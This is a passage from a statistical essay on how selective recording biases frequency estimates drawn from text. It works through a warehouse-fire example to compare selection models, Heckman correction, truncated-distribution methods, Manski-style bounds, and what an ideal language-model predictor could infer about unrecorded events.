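Because real effects differ between studies, the method compares whole distributions of results. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large studies with extra noise. This assumes that small and large studies examine effects of the same typical size. The assumption would fail if researchers used small samples when they expected large effects.

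Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, all of which another team had replicated. Using the replications, they estimated that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The second method gave 3.8%. After they corrected the original results for selection, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, up from 2. The replicating team had picked the most important significant finding in each paper, so the 2.9% reflects that choice as well as the journals' decisions.

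The estimates differed for other subjects. In research on minimum wages, statistically significant findings of reduced employment were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant findings. In research on mass deworming, selection seemed to favour insignificant results, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection. An analyst therefore can't assume that a rule estimated in one literature holds in another.

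Corrections for publication bias have sometimes failed when researchers could check them. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses, which pool published estimates, with preregistered replications by several laboratories on 15 psychology topics. Three standard corrections, one of them a selection model, did not bring the meta-analyses meaningfully closer to the replications. Selection may not have been the only problem, since confounding and measurement errors within studies can also distort a meta-analysis.

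### A variable that affects only recording

The economist James Heckman published a different correction in 1979, which uses a variable that affects whether a unit enters the sample but not the outcome. Suppose the outcome is the cost of a warehouse fire, and newspapers cover nearby fires almost regardless of cost but distant ones mainly when they are expensive. Recorded fires will then cost more, on average, the farther they are from a newsroom. If distance has no effect on cost, selection must be responsible for the increase, and the size of the increase shows how strong the selection is.

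In the model, y is the cost, x contains its measured causes and z contains the causes of recording, including distance:

$$y=\beta x+u,\qquad S=1 \text{ if } \gamma z+v>0$$

The terms u and v stand for everything unmeasured. If they follow a joint normal distribution and v has a variance of 1, the average cost among recorded fires is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,z,S=1]=\beta x+c\,\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varphi(\gamma z)}{\Phi(\gamma z)}$$

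Here Φ(γz) is the probability of recording, φ(γz) is the height of the standard normal curve at γz, and c measures how closely the unmeasured causes of cost and recording are related. The analyst first estimates each fire's recording probability and calculates λ from it. A regression of cost on x and λ then separates the effects of x from the effect of selection.

For example, suppose newspapers cover 90% of the fires near a newsroom and 50% of those farther away, so λ is 0.195 nearby and 0.798 farther away. If recorded fires cost an average of $102,000 nearby and $108,000 farther away, the average rises by $6,000 when λ rises by 0.603, so c is about $10,000. Subtracting c × 0.195 from the nearby average gives about $100,000, the true average for all fires.

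This calculation depends on distance having no effect on cost. Fires far from a newsroom may also be far from a fire station and burn for longer. If that explained the whole $6,000 difference, and selection did not depend on cost, the true averages would be $102,000 nearby and $108,000 farther away. The calculation would still give $100,000 for all fires, which is below both averages.

The analyst can run the regression even without a variable like distance, because λ is a curved function of x and the effect of x on cost is linear. The correction then relies entirely on that difference in shape. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, Heckman's method removes bias by assuming linearity and normality, and fire costs could easily violate both assumptions. A few very expensive fires would give the costs a long tail that a normal distribution lacks.

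Text also lacks the measured causes that, as Qiu and colleagues explain, Heckman's setting includes for everyone, even the people left out of the sample. A corpus has no entry for a fire that nobody wrote about, so an analyst can't tell from it that newspapers missed half of the distant ones. The fire brigade's list of addresses would supply the locations of the unreported fires, but it would also give the total of 180, so Heckman's method would then be useful mainly for quantities that the brigade doesn't record, such as costs. Without the list, an analyst could use capture–recapture to estimate coverage separately for near and distant fires, if the outlets were independent.

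### Completing a curve from its visible part

Truncated statistics is the study of samples that are missing part of the population's range. Suppose fire costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and a newspaper reports every fire above $120,000 and none below. The most common costs never appear in the newspaper, yet the reported fires contain enough information to estimate the mean.

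The reason is that the logarithm of a normal curve is a quadratic:

$$\ln f(y)=a+by+ky^2,\qquad \mu=-\frac{b}{2k},\qquad \sigma^2=-\frac{1}{2k}$$

Any three points on a quadratic fix the whole curve. With costs in thousands of dollars, the log height falls by 1.5 between 120 and 140, and by 2.5 between 140 and 160. The drop grows by 1 with each step of 20, so the standard deviation is 20. At lower costs, the same pattern means the curve falls by 0.5 between 100 and 120 and rises by 0.5 between 80 and 100, so its peak is at 100. About 16% of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above the mean, which here is above 120. If the newspaper reported 50 fires, there were about 315 in all.

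The answer depends on the choice of a normal curve. Costs are also often modeled with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost is normal. A log-normal curve can have exactly the same relative heights at $120,000, $140,000 and $160,000. But 31% of it lies above $120,000, so the same 50 reports would imply only about 161 fires, with a median cost of $113,000. Among reported fires, the two curves differ clearly only above $160,000, where the normal curve places less than 1% of them, so 50 reports are too few to show which curve is right. No number of reports could rule out a separate group of several hundred very cheap fires, which neither curve includes.

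The argument works for any distribution whose logarithm is a polynomial, because a polynomial's values on one interval determine its values everywhere. Qiu and colleagues use this to show that an average effect, such as how much sprinklers reduce the cost of fires, can be recovered when selection removes part of the range and keeps everything else. They also assume that there is no unmeasured confounding.

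Newspapers are usually more likely to report expensive fires but don't set a strict threshold, so reported losses cover the full range but their distribution is distorted. According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues deals with this case when selection depends only on the outcome. It assumes that the outcome is a function of its cause plus independent noise, and that the noise isn't normal, because normal noise causes problems for the method.

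Suppose that fire costs are normally distributed, averaging $100,000 without sprinklers and $80,000 with them, with a standard deviation of $20,000 in both groups. Writers prefer fires that cost about $90,000, and their chance of covering a fire follows a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of $20,000. The costs of the recorded fires are then also normally distributed, averaging $95,000 without sprinklers and $85,000 with them, with a standard deviation of about $14,100 in both groups. A region where sprinklers save only $10,000 and writers cover fires regardless of cost could produce exactly the same data.

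Other noise shapes can have features that selection doesn't move. If the noise has a sharp peak, the costs with and without sprinklers have peaks $20,000 apart. A smooth preference for recording certain costs can't move either peak, and a sharply peaked preference would add a peak at the same cost in both groups. The distance between the original peaks therefore still shows the saving.

Qiu and colleagues allow selection to depend on the cause as well as the outcome, and they replace the ban on normal noise with a minimum recording probability. This minimum excludes the example above, where the chance of coverage approaches zero for extreme costs. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the average effect is recoverable if and only if any two permitted worlds with different average effects produce different selected samples. This is almost the definition of recoverability, with families of distributions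 in place of a causal graph, so the practical value lies in finding families that satisfy the condition. They name the normal, Laplace, Pareto and log-normal distributions.

The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, seems to need a further restriction. Two Laplace curves with the same spread and peaks one scale unit apart never differ in height by more than a factor of 2.7, so a recording probability that varies between 13.5% and 100% could make one look like the other. If recording varied this way only among buildings with sprinklers, the same corpus would be consistent with two different values for the savings.

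Estimation is difficult even when the answer is unique in theory. In the health-records test where bias remained after correction, Qiu and colleagues had generated the outcomes to satisfy their assumptions, so a wrong family can't explain that bias. They suspect that too few people with some characteristics had received the treatment. Their estimators also default to the weakest selection that fits the data. This could mislead an analyst of news, where selection can be very strong.

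If analysts have good evidence from elsewhere about the shape of the distribution, these methods could help estimate the costs, casualties or duration of fires from text, but not the fire rate itself.

### When the sources copy one another

Each method treats the documents, or the events in them, as independent evidence. News reports often aren't independent, because outlets reprint agency stories, rewrite each other's articles and work from the same press releases.

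| Method | What it estimates | What the analyst must assume | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture | Number of events | Sources are independent, at least within groups of similar events | Total is too low |
| Publication models | Ratios of recording probabilities | Repeated outcomes are symmetric, or effects don't vary with precision | Repeated reports look like extra evidence |
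| Heckman's model | Average outcome | One variable affects recording only, and errors are normal | Distance from a newsroom matters less |
| Shape restrictions | Whole distribution or average effect | The distribution belongs to a known family | Curve is distorted if costly fires attract more copies |

Counting each fire once removes the extra copies, which largely solves the problem for publication models and shape restrictions. Their other assumptions remain hard to defend for text. News reports don't come with standard errors, so the method based on precision has no obvious counterpart, and there is seldom reason to believe that an outcome in the news follows one particular curve. For Heckman's model, copying can weaken the variable the correction relies on. Once an agency circulates every local story, distant fires receive nearly the same coverage as nearby ones, and the estimate depends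 mostly on the assumed normal distribution.

Copying distorts capture–recapture most directly, but an analyst can look for signs of it in shared sentences, credits to the same agency and the order in which articles appeared. The analyst can then merge the outlets that copy each other into one source. In the example where the newspaper and the website shared 72 fires, they covered 126 different fires between them. If an independent insurance newsletter covered 60 fires, 42 of them among the 126, the estimate is 126 × 60 / 42, or 180 again. Zens and Sigman made a similar check by merging international and non-governmental organisations, which gave a slightly higher number of incidents. An analyst of web text should merge outlets before deduplication, because keeping only one copy of a story deletes the evidence that a second outlet published it.

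Merging doesn't help if all the sources depend on something outside the corpus. Suppose the newspaper, website and newsletter all learn about fires from the brigade's daily bulletin, which leaves out ten small fires. None of the three can report those ten, even if their editors choose independently from the rest. The estimate will be 170, the number of fires in the bulletin, and nothing in the articles will show that ten are missing.

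## Corpus size, and bounds when the recording rule is unknown

If an analyst can't defend any of those assumptions, a larger corpus won't correct the estimate. Suppose the archive grows to cover a hundred identical regions, with a million warehouses in total and the same recording rule. It now holds 65,300 documents instead of 653, and fires still make up 24.8% of them. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for selection, narrows from 21.5–28.1% to 24.5–25.1%, around a figure far above the true rate of 1.8%.

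### The error of a selected sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for this error. Let y equal 1 for a warehouse that burned and 0 for one that didn't, and let E stand for an average over all N warehouses in the region. The fire rate in the corpus is the number of recorded fires divided by the number of recorded warehouses, which equals E[Sy]/E[S]. Subtracting the true rate gives

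$$\bar y_{\text{corpus}}-\bar y=\frac{E[Sy]}{E[S]}-E[y]=\frac{E[Sy]-E[S]\,E[y]}{E[S]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,y)}{f}$$

Here f is the recorded share of the population. A covariance is a correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables. The standard deviation of S is √(f(1−f)), so if σ is the standard deviation of y,

$$\bar y_{\text{corpus}}-\bar y=\rho\cdot\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\cdot\sigma$$

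For the warehouses, f is 0.0653, ρ is 0.457 and σ is 0.133. The error is 0.457 × 3.78 × 0.133, or 23 percentage points, which is the difference between 24.8% and 1.8%. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample as long as the documents report the outcomes correctly.

In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance. Its typical size is 1/√(N−1), or 0.01 for 10,000 warehouses, and it shrinks as the population grows, which is why a poll of a thousand people works about as well for a country as for a city. When writers prefer to record fires, ρ stays the same however many regions the archive covers, so the error grows relative to the standard error of a random sample of the same size. It is 46 times that standard error in the original corpus and 457 times with a hundred regions. Meng calls this growth the "Law of Large Populations".

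The formula also shows how large a random sample would have the same typical error as the corpus:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

The 653 documents have an effective sample size of a third of a warehouse. Their estimate of the fire rate has an error of 23 points, whereas picking one warehouse at random and guessing 100% if it had a fire and 0% if it didn't would give a typical error of 13 points.

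A corpus that covers half the population can be no more accurate than a small random sample. If writers recorded all 180 fires and half of the uneventful years, the corpus would describe 5,090 of the 10,000 warehouses and have a fire rate of 3.5%, nearly twice the true rate. A random sample of 58 warehouses would be about as accurate. Meng gives a larger example with a much weaker correlation, ρ = 0.05, in which data on half of the American electorate, about 115 million people, give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

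An analyst can't estimate ρ from the corpus, because S equals 1 for every unit in it. Borrowing a value of ρ from another corpus isn't safe either, because ρ also depends on how much writers record overall. If they recorded both fires and uneventful years a tenth as often, the error would still be 23 points, but ρ would fall to 0.14. The ratio of the two recording probabilities would stay at 18, so it describes the writers' preference for fires better than ρ does.

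### Surveys with millions of answers

Covid-19 vaccination offered a rare test of survey accuracy because the US government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in May 2021 |
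|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points too high |

If the official count was itself off by 5%, the error would be between 14 and 20 points for one large survey and between 11 and 17 points for the other. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a week of Delphi–Facebook responses in April was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The small survey recruited its panel by mail from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Its confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

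The Census survey weighted its answers by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points, so those variables didn't account for all of the selection. The errors of both large surveys grew from a few points in January, which distorted the trend, and in March their state rankings bore little resemblance to the official ranking. By May their rankings were much closer to the official one, even though the errors in the national rates had grown.

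*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%. A designed survey of about 2,700 did better, but its average error was still 14%.

### More captions with the same omissions

Larger datasets can also lack details that writers leave out. Kamath and colleagues studied vision-language models, which process images and text. They argue that people describing a picture say only what seems useful, so captions tend to omit spatial relations, the number of objects, what is absent and what happens before or after the scene. They searched the captions for keywords and checked samples by hand to estimate how often each kind of detail appears. They then tested how well five sizes of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, chose the right caption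 for an image.

| Kind of detail | Share of captions in LAION | Scores of the five models | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Counts | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |

The models score below chance on negation because they ignore the word "not". Each wrong caption denies something the picture shows, so a model that ignores "not" will choose it.

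To test the effect of scale, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in model size, number of training examples seen, and dataset size, which ranged from 80 million to 2 billion image–caption pairs. Neither larger models nor more data improved results for spatial relations or for before and after. Results for negation improved slightly, but the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate the models would need several orders of magnitude more computation to match people. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall.

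Captions changed when researchers asked people to describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from an older dataset, 2% of captions contained negation and 2% mentioned before or after. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of detail, these shares rose to 52% and 44%, while spatial relations rose from 8% to 14% and counts from 23% to 39%. Asking for captions of at least 50 words roughly doubled the spatial relations and counts but produced no negation and nothing about before or after.

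The evidence that such captions would improve a model is weaker. Kamath and colleagues further trained the model LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on ordinary data. The counting examples came from an existing dataset because the researchers lacked the resources to collect enough captions to train a new model. They also acknowledge that their scaling trends might not hold at much larger sizes. Some commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on spatial relations, but the reason is unclear because their developers don't publish the training data. The experiment also concerns missing details and the skills of models that process images, whereas the warehouse corpus has missing units and the aim is to estimate a frequency.

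### Bounds from a range of recording rates

An analyst who can't estimate the recording rule may still be able to limit it. As before, the region's odds of fire are the corpus odds divided by r, the ratio of the recording probabilities for a fire and an uneventful year, so limits on r give limits on the fire rate. If r lies between 5 and 50, then for old wiring

$$\frac{90/95}{50}\;\le\;\text{odds of fire}\;\le\;\frac{90/95}{5}$$

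Expressed as a probability, the fire rate is between 1.9% and 15.9%. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions restrict a statistic to a range but don't fix its value. Trying several values of r to see how the answer changes is a form of sensitivity analysis.

| r | Fire rate, old wiring | Fire rate, new wiring | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
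| 1 | 48.6% | 15.4% | 33 points | 3.2 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 3.5% | 12 points | 4.5 |
| 18 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 5 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.5 points | 5.1 |

The range of 1.9% to 15.9% does not include the uncertainty from having only 185 documents about old-wiring buildings. Including that uncertainty widens the range to roughly 1.4% to 20.2%. With a hundred times as many documents, it would be 1.8% to 16.3%. More documents would bring it closer to 1.9% to 15.9% but never make it narrower than that. *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters* describes the same behaviour for averages with missing data, where the intervals generally shrink to the range that the assumptions allow rather than to a single value.

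### Worst cases and stronger assumptions

The economist Charles Manski is known for bounds that require the size of the population but assume nothing about the missing units. If a register lists 10,000 warehouses and the corpus describes 653, of which 162 burned, then anywhere from none to all of the other 9,347 could have burned, so the region's fire rate is between 1.6% and 95.1%. The lower limit is close to the true 1.8% because writers recorded most of the fires, but the upper limit is useless. The width of the range equals the unrecorded share of the population, so these bounds work well for a survey that reaches nearly everyone but badly for most text.

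Researchers can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on the difference between the units they see and those they don't. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) illustrates this with six units whose values lie between 0 and 1. Researchers see three of them, which average 0.1, so the mean of all six must lie between 0.05 and 0.55. The true mean is 0.417. If the researchers assumed that the unseen average was within 0.2 of the seen one, they would put the overall mean between 0.05 and 0.20 and exclude the true mean. Before drawing a random sample, researchers can calculate how likely any given gap is, but they can't do this for a corpus.

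*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) applies both kinds of bound to election polls. It argues that weighting and filling in missing answers are useless when the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't respond. It also shows that if the limit on the difference between respondents and nonrespondents is the same in both directions, the range is centred on the ordinary poll estimate. That suits a pollster who doesn't know the direction of the error, but it would mislead an analyst of fire reports. An analyst who assumed that recorded and unrecorded warehouses differ by at most 10 points would put the region's fire rate between 15.5% and 34.2%. The actual difference is 24.6 points, because only 18 of the unrecorded warehouses burned.

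Limits on the recording probabilities avoid this problem. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, assume that every unit's chance of selection lies between two stated values, and find the smallest and largest averages those limits allow. They get the smallest average by treating units with high outcomes as the most likely to have been selected, so that each counts for little, and units with low outcomes as the least likely. They get the largest by doing the reverse. They applied the method to needles from a syringe programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

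If no warehouse is more than 50 times as likely to be recorded as another, this method puts the old-wiring fire rate between 1.9% and 97.9%. The upper end assumes that writers strongly prefer to record uneventful years. An analyst who is sure only that writers don't prefer such years can lower it to 48.6%, the rate in the corpus. Both calculations need a lower limit above zero on each warehouse's chance of being recorded. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) narrows the range further by assuming, for example, that the population's distribution is symmetric. This works for quantities such as fire costs, but not for yes-or-no outcomes, which have no shape to restrict.

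Population totals can also narrow the range of possible answers, even when they don't determine a single one. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) combine survey response rates and population averages with weak assumptions about selection. They applied the method to the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a health study with highly selected participants, and found that relatively few such figures could make the bounds informative.

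The number of warehouses has a similar effect here. The region had at least the 162 fires in the corpus, so it had at most 9,838 uneventful years. Writers recorded 491 of those years, or at least 5%. The probability of recording a fire can't exceed 100%, so r is at most 20. This narrows the range for old wiring from 1.9–15.9% to 4.5–15.9%, even though the register contains no data on fires or wiring.

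| What the analyst assumes or knows | Possible fire rates for old wiring |
|---|---|
| Nothing about r | 0–100% |
| No warehouse is over 50 times as likely to be recorded as another | 1.9–97.9% |
| Fires are at least as likely to be recorded as uneventful years | 0–48.6% |
| r is between 5 and 50 | 1.9–15.9% |
| r is between 5 and 50, and there are 10,000 warehouses | 4.5–15.9% |
| r is 18 | 5% |

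### When a range settles a question

A range is narrow enough if every value in it leads to the same decision. Suppose that rewiring a building pays for itself when the annual risk of fire exceeds 1%. The range of 1.9% to 15.9% is then narrow enough to justify rewiring, although its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. If rewiring pays for itself only above 10%, the same range is too wide, because it includes risks on both sides of that threshold.

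It is often easier to work backwards and ask what value of r would change the decision. For a threshold t,

$$r^{*}=\frac{90/95}{t/(1-t)}$$

With a threshold of 1%, r* is 94, so rewiring is worthwhile unless fires are more than 94 times as likely to be recorded as uneventful years. With a threshold of 10%, r* is 8.5, so the analyst only needs to know whether r is above or below 8.5, which may be easier to find out than its exact value.

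Evidence about r could come from a place or period with a complete count. Meng, for example, suggests using the errors of past election polls to judge how wrong the next ones might be. But selection can change direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a comparison of 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates, found errors from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, but most of the 34 were too high. Correcting the later surveys by the errors of the early ones would usually have made them worse. A range for r should therefore be wide enough to allow for such changes, and one successful audit is weak evidence for a narrow range.

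Comparisons can be easier to settle than rates. If writers ignore wiring, the odds ratio of 5.21 shows that old wiring is more dangerous than new wiring, even though their ranges overlap (1.9–15.9% for old, 0.4–3.5% for new). For r between 5 and 50, the risk ratio stays between 4.5 and 5.1.

If writers may respond to wiring as well, the two kinds of building need separate values of r, and

$$\text{OR}_{\text{population}}=5.21\times\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}$$

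If each value could lie anywhere between 5 and 50, the risk ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 44, so the corpus would no longer show which wiring is safer. But the conclusion would reverse only if the writers' preference for fires over uneventful years were more than 5.21 times as strong for old-wiring buildings as for new-wiring ones. It would be only twice as strong if reporters covered fires in new-wiring buildings half as often as other fires, as in an earlier example.

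## What an ideal text predictor could infer

An ideal text predictor, with unlimited training text and computation, would use every clue about r in the documents, including those an analyst with a spreadsheet might overlook. Only the corpus would limit what it could infer. Its training target is P(text | S=1), the distribution of recorded text. To match that distribution, it might model the world behind the text, including warehouses that no document mentions, but the log loss measures only how well it predicts the text.

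### The world and the cameras

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor that builds such a model. The paper starts from a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which developers train a model to predict what a security camera will show as it watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens so that the picture looks the same as before, so a perfect prediction of the picture doesn't establish whether the diamond is still there. But to predict pictures well in general, the model has to represent the vault, the camera, and whatever outside the picture might later affect the camera.

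For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data, from what people put on the internet to how developers scrape, filter and tokenize it. This includes everything the selection variable covers, plus everything that determines what a document says. Given a prompt, the predictor infers which states of the world could have produced that text, then uses them to predict what text is likely to come next.

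An ideal text predictor could represent the original region correctly. Its world model would contain 2,000 old-wiring warehouses with a fire rate of 5%, and its model of the recording process would include fires with probability 0.90 and uneventful years with probability 0.05. From these, it would predict a fire with probability 48.6% after the words "old wiring". Both percentages would be right, since 5% is the fire rate among the warehouses and 48.6% is the proportion of documents about them that report a fire.

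Hubinger and colleagues present this as one of several hypotheses; another is that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics. Even if the first hypothesis is right, they expect a model to represent writers' surroundings in more detail than remote parts of the world, because detail about remote parts improves its predictions less. A warehouse where nothing happened and nobody came is very remote in this sense.

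What a text says about the world also depends on what its writer believes. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a corpus as written by speakers with many different beliefs. The model's target is an average over those beliefs, weighted by how likely a contributor to the corpus is to hold each one. If reporters write ten times as much about warehouses as insurers do, the reporters' beliefs get ten times the weight, regardless of who is right. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) includes the context of each utterance in its model. Part of that context, such as the speaker's identity, can lie outside the text, so a predictor may have to guess whether an inspector or a reporter wrote a sentence.

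### Worlds with the same loss

The average log loss of a model π over recorded texts t is

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_t P(t\mid S=1)\,\ln \pi(t)$$

This formula doesn't include the population distribution. If two worlds produce the same recorded text, every model has the same loss in both, so training can't favour the model that describes the right world. Lemma 1 gave an example of two such worlds, the original region, where 5% of old-wiring warehouses burn, and the alternative region, where 48.6% do. A predictor that models the first region and a predictor that models the second would assign the same probability to each of the 653 documents.

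More documents of the same kind don't help distinguish the two regions. Suppose someone initially considers the original region 99 times as plausible as the alternative. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes those odds only if it is more probable in one region than in the other. These documents are equally probable in both, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after 653 documents or 65,300.

Since the loss cannot settle the matter, the obvious candidate for a neural network is its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Researchers often describe this tendency as a preference for simple solutions, which could do harm here. Describing the original region takes four numbers: the share of old wiring, the two fire rates and the ratio r. The alternative region takes only three, because its writers are equally likely to record any warehouse. A learner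 that favored fewer parameters would therefore arrive at the alternative, where nearly half of the old-wiring buildings burn every year. Chen and colleagues showed something related for causal models. Their conditioning operation turns a model with selection into one that reproduces the selected data without a selection step.

A real network's simplicity bias may not depend on parameter counts in this way. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) argues that most measures of complexity are hard to apply in practice and too coarse to distinguish between architectures. So we can't use "simplicity bias" to predict which region a given network would favour.

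Two language models with perfect test loss can still respond differently to prompts that have probability zero in training. *Position* (2024) gives an example in which every training text is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. Two such models agree on every prompt that follows this rule, but they can continue a prompt that breaks it in different ways. Similarly, suppose no document in a corpus of fire reports discusses the fire rate of all warehouses. When asked for that rate, one model with perfect loss on the reports can answer 5% and another 48.6%.

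### What else the corpus contains

If the archive includes the brigade's annual report, its total of 180 fires rules out the alternative region, which had 2,481. Some documents also describe how events come to be recorded. An editor might admit in a memoir that the paper never covered quiet years, and media researchers publish studies comparing news coverage with official counts. If such texts placed r between 5 and 50, an ideal predictor could reasonably put the fire rate for old wiring between 1.9% and 15.9%.

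The brigade's report of 180 fires is also consistent with a region that had 2,481 fires and a brigade that counted only 7% of them. An audit of the brigade would make that explanation less plausible, but someone could have falsified the audit. Each further kind of document makes the remaining alternatives more contrived, until a reader, or a predictor with sensible priors, would dismiss them.

A predictor also has to connect the documents, but it can predict much of the text without doing so. It could store "180 fires" as a figure found in annual reports and 48.6% as a figure found in local news, without representing that both describe the same region. This would not increase its loss unless some texts depend on the connection, such as an actuary's article explaining why the news makes old wiring look so dangerous. A predictor with a model of both the fires and the newspapers would better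 predict the article's next paragraph.

### Three ways to read out a fire rate

Even a predictor with the right world model would give different numbers depending on how someone questioned it. Suppose the archive also holds a fire authority's register. Each of the 10,000 warehouses has one line in it, which gives the warehouse's wiring and whether it burned.

In plain completion, the user writes "a warehouse with old wiring" and measures what share of the model's continuations report a fire. With the 653 reports alone, the share is 48.6%. With the register added, 190 of the 2,185 texts about old-wiring warehouses report a fire, so the share falls to 8.7%. That figure mixes two kinds of document and doesn't describe either one. The user also has to add up the many ways of saying that a building burned, and Wagner and Abend point out that it isn't obvious how to count a continuation such as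 "probably".

**Completion within a document type.** The user begins the prompt like a line of the register. The register lists every warehouse whether or not it burned, so its word probabilities match the event probabilities, and a fire gets 5%. This works only if the prompt leaves no doubt about the document type. If there is a 10% chance that the text comes from a news report, the predicted probability of a fire is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 48.6%, or 9.4%.

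Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text with metadata, such as the web address and date, so that users can specify the source more firmly. They note that metadata is also only an observation and could be faked or mislabelled. Their example with GPT-3.5 shows how much a source label can matter. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, it wrote an introduction to a report that supposedly contained one. They tried each prompt only once, on a model that had been through further training. The example is also a warning, because it is easier for a model to produce text claiming a solution than to produce a solution.

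**Stated estimate.** The user asks what percentage of old-wiring warehouses burn in a year, and the model writes a number.

| Readout for old wiring | 653 reports only | Reports and register |
|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | 48.6% | 8.7% |
| Completion of a register line | Training leaves it open | 5% |
| Stated estimate | Training leaves it open | 5%, if the model uses the register |

In the middle column, the reports don't show what a register would contain. The model would have to extrapolate from its world model, and it could achieve perfect loss with a world model of either region.

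### The case for stated estimates

Wagner and Abend argue that the stated estimate is the only one of these outputs meant to represent the probability of an event. They distinguish three tasks that look alike: continuing a text as people would, which is what pretraining teaches; giving the best answer to a question; and reporting how probable something is.

A model trained to answer correctly can give an answer a probability that matches neither its frequency in the corpus nor its frequency in the world. Suppose someone asks whether a particular warehouse with old wiring burned last year, and the only information available is that the risk is 5%. Always answering "no" is right 95% of the time, while answering "yes" in a random 5% of cases, to match the risk, is right only 90.5% of the time. The model should therefore give "yes" a probability near zero. Many researchers have compared such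 probabilities with how often the answers are correct and concluded that models are overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, because training a model to give the best answer doesn't reward it for matching its probabilities to the risks.

The conflict disappears when the respondent is asked for the probability itself. A respondent who believes that the risk is 5% answers most accurately by writing "5%". The belief may still be wrong, so Wagner and Abend's claim is about the output's target rather than its accuracy. They acknowledge that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but regard this as a fault that better models and ordinary later training can reduce. Removing a bias from the word probabilities, by contrast, would mean changing the training data or the loss.

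They make the same argument about opinions. In a 2022 survey, about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. If a model reproduced those answers, one user in ten would get a fully confident answer that the Earth is flat. A more useful answer would give both the scientific evidence and the share of people who believe this. Raw text is a worse guide to opinion than the survey, because nobody sampled or weighted the people who wrote it.

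Wagner and Abend also describe the opposing view, that word probabilities are good enough. In one version, the probabilities of ordinary text can serve as event probabilities, perhaps after a simple transformation. In another, the probabilities of answers to questions can also serve as event probabilities. The arithmetic of best answers counts heavily against the second version. The first is stronger than they allow if the recording rule is known. Dividing the odds of 90 to 95 by an r of 18 is a simple transformation that turns 48.6% into 5%. If recording depends only on fire, old wiring's share of fires and the odds ratio need no transformation. Word probabilities therefore suffice for whatever the corpus distribution already determines, and for fire rates once r is known.

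When a model that has only been pretrained states an estimate, its probability of writing "5%" depends on what people write in answer to questions like the one it was asked. If three-quarters of the people who estimated a risk had read only the news and wrote "50%", and the rest were actuaries who wrote "5%", the model would write "50%" three times out of four. This is why Wagner and Abend emphasize later training.

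That training can reintroduce the selection effect. A common way to score a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a fire counts as 1 and no fire as 0. The probability with the best average score is the frequency of fires among the cases used for scoring. If developers take those cases from the news archive, the best probability to state for old wiring is 48.6%. To make it 5%, they would need cases chosen without regard to the outcome, such as lines from the register.

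### Prompting for an unrecorded warehouse

Of the 9,347 warehouses outside the original corpus, only 18 (0.19%) burned. If setting S to 0 in the prompt let a user sample from these warehouses, the user could combine them with the recorded ones to get the region's true fire rate.

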